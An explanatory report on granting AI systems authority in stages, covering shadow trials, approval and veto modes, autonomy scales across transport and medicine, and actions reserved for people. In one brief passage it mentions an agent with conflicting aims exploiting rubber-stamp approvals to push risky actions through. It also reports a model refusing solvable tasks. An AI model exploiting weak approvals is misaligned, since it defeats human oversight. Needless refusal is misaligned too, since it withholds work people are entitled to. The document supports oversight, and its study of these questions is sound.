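# Graduated autonomy for AI in high-stakes operations: shadow, supervised and bounded modes, and the actions kept for people

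## What it means to give a machine authority

Graduated autonomy means expanding, step by step, what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do without asking a person. Organisations use it when a wrong action could injure someone or do irreversible damage, as in running a power grid, a chemical plant or a gas network. Typically, the system first makes decisions that are not carried out, so that engineers can compare them with what people did. It then acts with a person's approval, or while a person watches and can stop it. Later it may act alone, within limits on place, time and type of action. These ordered levels and the rules for moving between them form a ladder, and people can move a system down it as well as up.

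### Capability and authority

A system's capability is what it can do, while its authority is what people permit it to do without asking. They can withdraw that permission. Human jobs often separate the two as well. A bookkeeper may know how to pay a large invoice but still need a manager's signature to do it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, applied the distinction to AI agents, software systems that use AI models to take actions as well as answer questions. They treat an agent's autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it run without its user, as a design choice separate from its abilities. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a much weaker one run unattended if its job is simple enough. Their example of a weaker agent has access to little more than a calculator and works through large volumes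 of sums in the background. A test of ability therefore cannot measure how much authority a system has, yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of the criteria and tests in use.

An organisation may have good reason to let a system do less than it can. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work, decides how much to allow. Assessors first rate what a system can do, which sets the upper limit on its permissions. They then choose how much to permit within that limit by asking how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it and who would answer for it.

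The company runs two of its working systems one level of autonomy below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling operations. It could plan and carry out a whole repair from a single instruction, but a person supervises it because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data further along. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company only lets it advise, because engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. While it only advises, an engineer has a chance to catch its bad recommendations.

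Zheng and colleagues accept that running a system at its ceiling, with no gap, may be appropriate where an organisation understands the risks well and manages them. They leave the evaluation of their framework to later work, so the two systems illustrate how its reasoning is applied but are not evidence that it prevents accidents.

### One valve, five arrangements

Suppose the pressure in a large gas main drops sharply. The pipe may have ruptured, in which case escaping gas can feed a fire until someone closes the valves on either side of the break. The drop could also come from a failed sensor or a power station starting to draw gas. Closing the valves on an intact pipe would cut off homes, and crews might have to visit buildings one by one before turning the supply back on. An AI system reads the same sensors as the operator in the control room, and the gas company can divide the work between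 them in five ways.

The most cautious option is shadow mode, in which the system receives live data and records what it would do, but none of its decisions take effect. For example, it might record that it would have closed a valve at 2.04, but it sends nothing to the valve or the operator's screen. Engineers later compare the record with what the operator did and what the repair crew found.

The company may instead let the system advise, for example by displaying a recommendation to close the valve, which the operator can follow or ignore. The system still doesn't operate the valve, but a wrong recommendation can now lead the operator to a wrong decision. Advice therefore falls between shadow mode and the modes in which the system acts.

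In supervised mode, a system's actions take effect only after a person approves them, or while a person watches and can veto them. With approval, the system prepares a command to close a valve, for example, and the operator confirms it. With a veto, the system announces that it will close the valve in sixty seconds, and the operator can cancel. The two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy with another alarm and doesn't respond, the valve stays open under approval but closes under a veto.

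Finally, the system may close the valve by itself and report afterwards. The company might allow this only for certain valves, when two independent sensors agree, and for one section of pipe at a time. These limits form an envelope, and a system that acts inside it without case-by-case approval is in bounded mode. If the pressure drops somewhere outside the envelope, the operator decides whether to close the valve.

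Engineers often describe these arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the action cannot go ahead without their approval, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. If nobody takes part in the individual action, people are out of the loop. A single system can have people in different positions for different actions. The gas company might let the system close valves by itself but require a person to order them reopened, because gas that returns to a building where a flame has gone out can collect there and explode. Reopening would then be a reserved action, one that only a person may authorise, however well the system performs.

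Pipelines already use both valves that people control and valves that act on their own, and neither kind needs AI. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) requires shut-off valves on most new or entirely replaced large pipelines that carry gas over long distances. Its *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022) accepts either a remote-control valve, which a person closes from a distance, or an automatic shut-off valve, which closes by itself when conditions in the pipe reach a set point. The automatic valve shows that a machine can have full authority to take an action even when its capabilities are very limited.

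The rule is meant to prevent slow responses to ruptures. Companies took 95 minutes to respond to a rupture on a gas line of the Californian utility PG&E, and 18 hours in an accident on a line of the pipeline company Enbridge, according to PHMSA's *Valve Rule Fact Sheet*. Operators must now close the valves as soon as practicable, and at most 30 minutes after they identify a rupture. That leaves time for a person to approve the closure. Operators must also decide whether a suspected rupture is real, and slides on the rule from the National Academies list a requirement for written procedures to confirm this. The 30-minute limit does not cover the time an operator spends on that decision before identifying a rupture.

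### What makes an operation high-stakes

The gas main has the features that make people cautious about machine authority, most obviously that errors can hurt people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the dangers of AI in industrial control. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, water treatment works and traffic signals.

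The agencies also warn that when an AI system directly influences the controls, a problem can grow before the operators know it exists. A veto does little good if the operator learns of the action too late. The agencies therefore advise companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

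Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that a small fault in tightly connected infrastructure can grow into a general outage, often spreading from one sector to the next through electricity and communications networks. For example, a gas valve that closes by mistake may cut off fuel to a power station that supplies a hospital.

AI systems learn from past records, and the records of a well-run network cover mostly ordinary days. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that in a truly new situation a system may fail to act, fall back on a routine that no longer fits, or behave erratically. This makes it hard for a system to prove itself before it receives more authority, because it could run for years without an error on the gas main and never encounter a rupture, the event the valve is there for. They acknowledge that stress and too much information degrade human judgement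 in a crisis, but they think people keep an advantage in reading the context, weighing values and seeing that the problem itself has changed.

One proposal matches the form of oversight to the task. It sets out four modes for critical infrastructure, the systems that a society's vital functions depend on.

| Oversight mode | The person's part | Tasks for which it is meant |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | No routine part; safety constraints and fallbacks are in place beforehand | Routine operation, and physical stabilisation too fast for people, such as balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds |
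| On the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Steady running, and predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| In the loop | Must approve before the system can proceed | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, and other decisions in which an error could cause major harm |
| In command | Sets the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation | Crises, unexpected events and recovery from disasters |

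A person can be in command without being in the loop. Whoever wrote the limits for the gas valve is in command of it, even if the system closes it a hundred times without approval. Sharma and Pursiainen expect one installation to use several modes at once, or to switch between them as conditions change, so the modes are not stages that a system passes through as it earns trust. For hospital robots, they make human approval the default. For spacecraft, where signals take a long time to arrive, they accept full automation or distant supervision in routine work and keep the mission's strategic choices for people.

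The scheme is a conceptual proposal without measurements, and it works best for tasks that fit one row of the table. Closing the gas valve fits two, because a rupture is urgent, which favours automation, but closing the valve wrongly could do serious harm, which favours approval. Reopening it is easier to classify, since Sharma and Pursiainen want a person's consent before service is restored.

### Staged authority as common advice

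Governments and AI developers now widely recommend that organisations extend authority in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend "graduated autonomy" in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to give agents more access and independence in phases, evaluate them continuously, and take authority back after failures. They also say that high-impact actions should wait for a person's approval, and that designers or operators should decide which actions those are. An agent that decided for itself when to ask would in effect set its own authority. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the core advice to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and then expand.

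More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes and academics, reached a similar position in the consensus that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. Their principle of human oversight holds that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, so people should decide at fixed points. The organisation chooses these points according to the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. It can relax its approval requirements where agents prove reliable, so an agent has to earn wider autonomy. The contributors want developers to base that relaxation on data about the agent's performance.

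The six agencies support graduated autonomy but say that, for now, organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which excludes operating a gas main. They also advise continuous evaluation but give no figure for how much good performance would be enough.

A system's good record can justify fewer approvals only up to a point. Its reliability may improve with a better model or more practice, but *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. Ten thousand correct decisions about a valve would make a mistaken reopening less likely, but no easier to undo. An organisation that grants autonomy in stages therefore has to decide what evidence justifies each increase and which actions it should never hand over.

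## How the levels of machine authority are defined

An organisation can extend a system's authority in stages only if people can tell one stage from the next. Engineers, regulators and doctors have proposed many scales for this purpose. Some measure how much of the work a machine does, and others measure whose consent it needs before it acts.

### Ten levels for a single decision

The most widely cited scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a person and a computer could share control of vehicles that search for and recover underwater objects. Nobody could yet build a robot that did the whole job unaided, so Sheridan and Verplank listed ten ways of dividing the work. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, presents these levels as a response to the view, common in 1978, that a system was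 either automated or not.

At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. At levels 2 to 4 the computer gives advice, offering all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. The computer begins to act at level 5. Later writers condensed the original three-page table into a short list, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces. In that list, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", and at level 7 it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human". Levels 5 to 7 match three of the arrangements for the gas valve: approval, a veto, and acting alone with a report afterwards.

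At levels 8 and 9 the computer can do no more than at level 7, but it tells the person less. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. The scale therefore combines permission to act with the duty to report, though a company may want to set the two separately. For example, a company could let a system close valves alone for years and still require it to report every closure.

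The original table also had a narrower purpose than the list. Johnson and colleagues point out that its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". A level therefore described one decision, and a machine that made many decisions could have many levels. Sheridan later said that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

People who work with automation may not need ten levels. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, mentions aircraft operators who recognise only three: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight computer on for hours.

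### Scoring four stages separately

A single number cannot describe how automated a system is if it does most of the analysis but takes no action, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

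Suppose an AI system on the gas main collects readings from 300 sensors every second and calculates the probability of a rupture. No operator could do this by hand, so the system scores high on gathering and analysing. It then recommends closing one valve, which is level 4 of ten for deciding. The operator closes the valve, so the system scores low on acting.

An automatic shut-off valve has the opposite profile, because it does hardly any analysis but decides and acts without anyone's consent.

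A system that scores low for acting can still have considerable influence. Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power when a computer filters the options and the person has no other way to know what they are. If the gas system displays its recommendation but leaves out a sensor reading that contradicts it, the operator still makes the decision, but on evidence the system selected.

### Cars, trains and aircraft

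In transport, the engineering body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in a standard it last revised in 2021, and urban railways use five grades of automation (GoA). In aviation, EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes four levels of AI. The table matches these scales approximately, by what the person still has to do.

| The person's part | Cars (SAE) | Urban trains | Aviation (EASA) |
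|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task, perhaps with information, warnings or automatic protection | Level 0 | GoA 0 and 1 | Levels 0 and 1 |
| Shares the task with the system, or watches it throughout | Levels 1 and 2 | GoA 2 | Level 2 |
| Remains available in case the system needs help | Level 3 | GoA 3, with an attendant on board | Level 3, with a person at a distance |
| Has no part during the operation | Levels 4 and 5 | GoA 4 | Level 3, with nobody present |

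The same number can mean different things on different scales. At Level 3 in a car, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals, while at Level 3 in aviation there may be no person to take over. At SAE Levels 4 and 5, the car does not need a person to take over. These two levels differ only in where the car can drive itself, which is within stated conditions at Level 4 and wherever a human driver could at Level 5.

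The aviation levels are also at different stages of development. EASA refined its guidance for Level 1 and added guidance for Level 2 in March 2024, but only published a draft covering Level 3 in June 2026. EASA (2026) invited comments on that draft until 12 August and described it as opening the way to new types of operation.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice and define their levels by the user's role. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent and the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

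At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and does the research while the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a document. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who divides the tasks with the agent and can take over its share at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work and asks for advice, and the user can pause it or request changes but may have no way to take over directly.

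At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot continue alone, for example when it needs a password or consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the agent's activity logs and switch it off.

An approver in this scheme has less control than the person at Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, who approves every action. Feng and colleagues let users specify in advance which actions need approval, but acknowledge that an agent may struggle to recognise which other actions are consequential. Two companies could both say that a person approves their agents' actions, even if that person sees every action at one company and only a few at the other.

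### Where case-by-case consent ends

Medicine needs a clear line between a system that prepares a treatment and one that gives it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels, based mainly on who has authority to carry out an action and whether a person must authorise each case. The examples in the table apply these levels to dosing a blood-thinning drug.

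| Level | What the system provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Information | Displays the patient's latest clotting results |
| A1 | Advice | Recommends a lower dose |
| A2 | Execution after a person confirms | Prepares the order, which a doctor must release |
| A3 | Delegated action within limits | Changes the dose itself, within a range the doctor has set |
| A4 | Adaptive management | Manages the dose for months and revises its plan as the patient changes |

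At A2, the system starts to prepare actions that a computer could carry out directly. Liu and Liu require a person to authorise each action before release, and the authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, the system can act without anyone authorising that case at the time, so bounded mode begins at this level.

Other medical writers make a similar distinction. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) treats its Level 3 as the critical point because the system moves from giving advice to carrying out tasks a dentist has delegated. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) separates drafting an order for a doctor to approve from placing the order.

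Liu and Liu assign levels to a task and an action within a workflow, so the same software can have different levels in different hospitals. Software that recommends a dose is at A1 in a hospital where the doctor reads the recommendation and types the order, and at A2 in one where the software fills in the order for the doctor to release. Liu and Liu accept that a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2, and they do not treat the top of the scale as a goal.

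### Three hard cases

A veto window, such as the gas operator's sixty seconds to cancel a closure, is hard to classify because the system acts unless the person cancels. It is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. In an aircraft, a similar arrangement would fit EASA's Level 2, at which a system can act automatically under human oversight. In a hospital, it would be A3 because silence is not explicit authorisation.

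These scales differ on whether a person's attention can substitute for consent. It can do so only if someone is paying attention, so the veto is a form of supervision when the company requires an operator to be at the desk. If the announcement can appear while the desk is empty, the system is acting alone after a delay, and the company should treat this as bounded mode.

The operator also needs enough time to decide whether to intervene. At level 6 in the 1978 table, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it", whereas in the condensed list the human has only a restricted time. If checking a second sensor takes three minutes, an operator with a sixty-second window must decide whether to cancel the closure before the check is finished.

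A doctor who releases every order without reading it keeps the system at A2 only nominally. The authorisation is explicit and specific to the case, but it isn't informed, as Liu and Liu's definition requires. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping" and warn that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit it to get risky actions approved.

They also criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for using what a model can do unaided as a threshold for risk. If a user can approve with a single click, an agent that needs approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it unaided, though it may look less dangerous. An organisation therefore needs to know both what its rules require and whether its approvers really check, because the level alone does not show this.

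The third difficulty is that one system often needs several levels. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (2026) recommends specifying which actions a kidney-care agent may take automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which it must escalate. For example, an agent might monitor laboratory results and detect missing tests by itself, but need confirmation for actions with greater consequences for the patient.

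The right level can also vary between cases of the same task. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system should act alone for some patients and only support clinicians with others. To describe such a system accurately, a hospital would have to specify which patients each level covered, as well as which actions.

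### The objection that levels mislead

Some critics want to abandon levels. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department stop using them. It argued that a machine can be at several levels at once, because it may need a person for some functions and perform others alone. It also thought that levels drew designers' attention to the computer when they should be studying how the computer and its operator work together. Johnson and colleagues, including Jeffrey Bradshaw, had made a similar case in 2011, and Bradshaw returned to it in a 2013 article on myths about autonomous systems.

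Part of their objection is that autonomy has more than one dimension. Johnson and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to work without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A computer that can do every part of a task but starts only when a person tells it to is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed.

Feng and colleagues propose a test for assigning levels to agents. Evaluators first give the agent a task without help, then involve a user more and more until it succeeds often enough. The less help the agent needs, the higher its level. However, the test does not distinguish agents that need a person because they lack the skill from those whose designers made them wait for consent.

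Whether a machine counts as fully autonomous also depends on how broadly someone defines its task, and almost any machine qualifies if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US military research agency DARPA. Some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they failed at the whole task. Someone who defined the task as following an empty road could still have called them fully autonomous.

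The critics also object that levels make it seem that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. Before automation, the operator on the gas main reads the gauges and closes the valves. Once the system can close a valve unless the operator vetoes it, the operator has to follow what the system is about to do, understand why, and judge quickly whether to stop it. This new work may be harder than the work it replaces. Johnson and colleagues observe that level 6 assumes a person is monitoring the computer, yet their adapted excerpt of the table lists no function for stopping the computer.

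They want designers to start with what the person and the machine need from each other, which a rating such as "level 5" does not specify. To approve an action well, a person may need to know the system's reasons and how confident it is. The system may need to know the person's preferences and any constraints on what it does.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with the researcher David Kaber that models of automation based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models' predictions often differ from what happens in practice, so even when a task is divided into four stages, a designer cannot tell from the level of automation how well people will perform.

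### Levels for actions instead of systems

Sheridan replies in his book that the 1978 paper was never intended to guide design. Its levels can still serve the more modest purpose of recording what a system may do and what a person must do. They do this best when an organisation assigns them to individual actions, as the original table did, and names the person responsible at each level.

For the gas main, such a record might state that when two sensors agree, the system may close a valve and the control-room operator must read its report within five minutes. When the sensors disagree, the system may only prepare the command, and the operator must check a third reading before approving it. Only the shift supervisor may order a valve reopened. Each entry covers one action under stated conditions, so the record does not label the whole system semi-autonomous. Liu and Liu suggest a similar document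 for hospitals, which they call an automation scope of practice.

Assigning a role helps only if someone can perform it. EASA warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. At the gas company, one operator might be able to read each report within five minutes on an ordinary day, but not during a storm, when twenty valves close within an hour.

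The record also needs to cover the consequences of an error, because these can differ greatly between two actions at the same level. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (2026) compares a tool that summarises administrative documents with one that explains a trial to people deciding whether to take part. Both might have the same autonomy, but a mistake by the second could affect someone's consent to an experiment. The review therefore rates autonomy and impact separately and uses both to decide how strict the controls should be.

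*Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026) recommends reporting four things for hospital robots: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without a person, and who approves high-risk actions and remains accountable. This gives a fuller picture than a single level, but it takes more work to write down and keep up to date.

Assigning levels to actions separately can miss dangers that arise when individually safe actions are combined. A gas company might let one system close a valve and another reduce the pressure in a neighbouring pipe, and the two actions together could cut off a hospital's gas supply. Liu and Liu propose controls for interacting systems as well as for single actions. They leave independent evaluators to determine whether different assessors would give the same action the same level, and whether hospitals could manage the extra work.

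## Shadow mode, in which the system decides but does not act

Before an organisation lets a system act, it needs to know how the system would decide in the organisation's own control room or clinic. Shadow mode shows this without risk to anyone, because the system's decisions are logged but not carried out. Hospitals usually call this a silent trial, and *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also lists the names "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". Carmakers have used the same method in driver assistance. In October 2016 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said that the company's new cars would run its self-driving software in the background while a person drove, so that engineers could compare the software's decisions with the driver's.

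### How a shadow trial works

Because the system works from live data, it must make each decision when someone would need it, and the decision is logged before the outcome is known. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. Over six months, a model predicted at admission how long each of 1,052 heart patients would stay. Staff couldn't see the predictions, so these didn't affect when a child went home, and the researchers could compare them with the actual stays.

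Comparing the log with what people did can give a very different impression from comparing it with what turned out to be right. Suppose the pressure in the gas main drops sharply 40 times in a year, and the system and the operator make the same decision in 36 cases. In the other four, the system would have closed a valve that the operator left open, and repair crews find a rupture in one of them. The 90% agreement rate doesn't show that the operator missed a rupture or that the system would have closed the valve needlessly three times.

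The results can also help an organisation set up the system. An NHS service ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode and reviewed its outputs afterwards, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026). The team used the findings to choose the software's settings and to prepare its safety case, the documented argument that the software is safe to use.

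### Benchmarks, replays and simulations

Developers can also test a system with benchmarks, replays and simulations before they connect it to live data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, so it costs little to run and is easy to repeat. In a replay, the system receives records of real past cases, with only the information that people had at the time. A gas company could replay every rupture of the past thirty years in an afternoon, whereas a shadow trial can test the system only on ruptures that happen during the trial. A simulation is a software model of the pipe or the road that responds to the system's actions, so it can show their effects to the extent that the model is accurate.

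The advantage of shadow mode is that it tests the system on inputs nobody has selected or tidied. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) recommends it because live data reflect the real mix of patients, scanners and working routines, which past data may not. In live use, sensors fail, staff leave fields blank, and software updates change file formats. Problems like these have caused some of the largest failures in silent trials.

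### Silent trials in hospitals

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys will need surgery. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a kidney that needs surgery above one that does not. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on past images that the team had held back from training, but 0.50 on live patients between August and December 2020. At the team's chosen threshold, it flagged all 523 kidneys as needing surgery.

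The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the live ones were PNGs. When the team saved the live images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. They had found this fix using the same live data, so a second silent trial was a fairer test, and there the retrained model scored 0.91. No clinician had seen the faulty predictions, so they affected nobody's treatment.

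In a more recent trial, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that reads cancer patients' notes for the side effects of immunotherapy. They measured its performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses real cases or raises false alarms. On 263 past notes, the agent scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects. They then ran it silently for three months on 884 new notes, where it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones.

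These figures are not strictly comparable, because the live score also covers whether the treatment caused the side effect and how certain the doctor was. But the agent had also scored at least 0.92 on those questions for current side effects in the old notes, so the wider measure probably doesn't explain the fall. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to changes in the patients, the note templates and the way clinicians wrote.

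The drop in performance from validation to live use can also be small. *From prediction to practice* (2026) reports a 13-month silent test of a model that predicted which patients would miss MRI appointments. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 on validation data to 0.61 on 5,882 live appointments. The validation score was already modest, so the trial mainly confirmed that the model was weak.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development, including silent trials. The review found that strong results on past data often did not hold in new settings, although one model that ran in real time with its outputs hidden remained stable. Most of the studies came from rich countries, and many concerned medical imaging. According to the review, there is no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial. A supplier's statement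 that its product has passed one therefore means little until the buyer knows what the trial measured, for how long and against what standard.

### Agents that map disasters

Satellite mapping after disasters shows how shadow mode could fit into a longer sequence of tests. After a flood or an earthquake, analysts turn satellite images into maps that emergency services use to send rescue teams and distribute aid. AI agents can now do parts of this work by finding images, running analysis tools and writing code. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the work the published evidence would justify handing over to them.

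In an audit of twelve benchmark studies of agents that work with satellite images or maps, only one study repeated its runs to see whether an agent would give the same answer again. Three included unanswerable tasks, which test whether an agent admits that it cannot answer, for example because cloud covers the flooded area. None measured calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right.

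The benchmarks' own results also gave reasons for caution. One set of agents completed 79.7% of its tasks, but only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. In a benchmark based on 45 disasters, the best agent was less accurate than an expert's sequence of steps by 7 percentage points on tasks that needed two or three tool calls, and by 56 points on tasks that needed eleven or more.

Models that were good at solving tasks weren't always good at declining unsolvable ones. In another benchmark, the model that did best on solvable tasks, Claude Sonnet 4, rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90% of them, but it also rejected about 23% of the tasks it could have attempted. A test that counted only correct refusals would not have shown these mistaken ones. Across three benchmarks, Angelidis and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and correct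 refusal, though with 8 to 11 models in each, they could easily have missed one.

#### Measuring repeated success

An emergency service needs an agent that gets the same task right every time, and average accuracy can conceal how far an agent is from that. Angelidis and colleagues therefore recommend a measure called pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of a task are all correct. If an agent gets *c* runs right out of *n*, the estimate is:

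C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose an agent maps the same flood five times and gets it right four times, an accuracy of 80%. There are ten ways to choose three of the five runs. Six include the failed run and four contain only correct runs, so the estimated chance of three correct runs is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing 80% would give 51%, but with so few runs this method overstates the chance on average.

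The measure also separates agents that have the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each attempt five tasks five times. One gets four tasks right every time and always fails the fifth, while the other fails once on every task. Both are 80% accurate, but the chance that three randomly chosen runs of the same task are all correct averages 80% for the first agent and 40% for the second. An analyst who knows which task the first agent fails can take it over, whereas the second agent could fail on any of them.

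#### From benchmark to conditional autonomy

Angelidis and colleagues propose five stages, each with a condition that an agent must meet before it moves on.

| Stage | Setting | What the service measures | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some of them unanswerable | Accuracy, repeated success, refusals, calibration and cost | Stable repeated success, and refusals above the service's threshold |
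| Replay | Archived emergencies | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered, validity of the evidence cited, and time taken | Results within the service's normal quality tolerance |
| Shadow | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful refusals and analysts' time saved | Performance that holds across types of disaster |
| Supervised | Outputs go through the normal quality checks | Rejections and the effort of correction | Few rejections over a set period |
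| Conditional autonomy | Minor sub-tasks only | Continuous monitoring for changes in performance | None; the service withdraws authority if performance drifts |

Replay is practical in this field because public archives hold the dated requests from past emergencies, the images available at the time and the maps that analysts delivered. An agent can attempt the same job with the same materials, at no risk to anyone. Angelidis and colleagues want developers to test agents on events held out of training, since an agent trained on data from one earthquake may map that earthquake well but be unable to map the next.

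They conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles, such as finding images and drafting maps for an analyst to edit. No benchmark reports both repeated success and refusals, so no agent has formally passed even the first stage. No one has published a replay or shadow trial of such an agent either.

The twelve studies are a selection, and Angelidis and colleagues took the figures from the original papers without rerunning the tests. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, and newer ones may well score higher. The conclusion depends less on the age of the models than the accuracy figures do, because higher scores on the same benchmarks would not replace the missing tests. Under the proposal, each service sets its own thresholds, including how many clean cases justify promotion.

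### The effects of the system's own actions

In shadow mode, a person's decisions determine what happens next. Suppose a driving system would steer slightly too far left every second. While a person drives, the car stays in the middle of the lane, so each of the system's decisions starts from a good position and each error looks small. If the system were steering, the errors would add up until the car left the lane.

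Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores from recorded drives, where nothing responds to the system, with scores from simulated traffic, which responds to what the system does. Across seven systems, they found no significant correlation between staying close to the recorded path and driving well in the simulation. The system with the smallest error on recordings had the second-worst driving score in simulation.

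Newer scores, which check for collisions and progress along the road, predicted driving performance much better. Across eight systems, the ranking by score and the ranking in simulation had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. One very cautious system still fell from third place to fifth because the simulation penalised slow driving. The samples are small, but they suggest that engineers should score each decision in a shadow log by its likely consequences as well as by its similarity to what a person did.

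Simulation can reveal some of these effects before anyone takes a risk. In supervised mode, engineers can see what approved actions do to real equipment, but a person may still interrupt a sequence that is going wrong. Engineers can observe long sequences of unassisted actions in the real world only in bounded mode, which is a reason to begin that mode with small, reversible actions.

One advantage of shadow mode over these later stages is that nobody acts on the system's predictions, so engineers can check them against outcomes the system has not changed. In the later stages, if the system predicts a rupture and the operator lowers the pressure in response, the pipe may hold and the prediction will look like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues describe research in which this kind of feedback made successful models appear to get worse.

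### How staff respond

People may ignore a system's advice, follow it too readily or learn from it, and none of this happens while its outputs are hidden. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found that staff often ignored correct advice from an early version of its AI assistant, which gave advice only when asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a later version that checked every visit in the background and showed a red alert for serious problems. Among clinicians who used it, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests they had learned to avoid the errors. The tool's effect also grew after Penda began actively encouraging staff to use it.

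Gallifant and colleagues saw a different response when they showed their agent's answers to 17 research staff. With the agent's help, the staff's agreement on how severe a side effect was rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the share of notes on which a person graded every current side effect correctly rose only from 19.4% to 25.9%. Anchoring on the agent's answers may explain both gains, and the researchers warn that it could lead to automation complacency.

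An organisation can study how staff respond to a system's outputs once staff see them, first as advice and then in supervised mode. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) recommends using reviewers' edits, overrides and workload as evidence at that point. When a system acts before anyone reviews its decisions, the evidence comes from its actions, the cases it escalates and later audits.

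### Events too rare to occur in the trial
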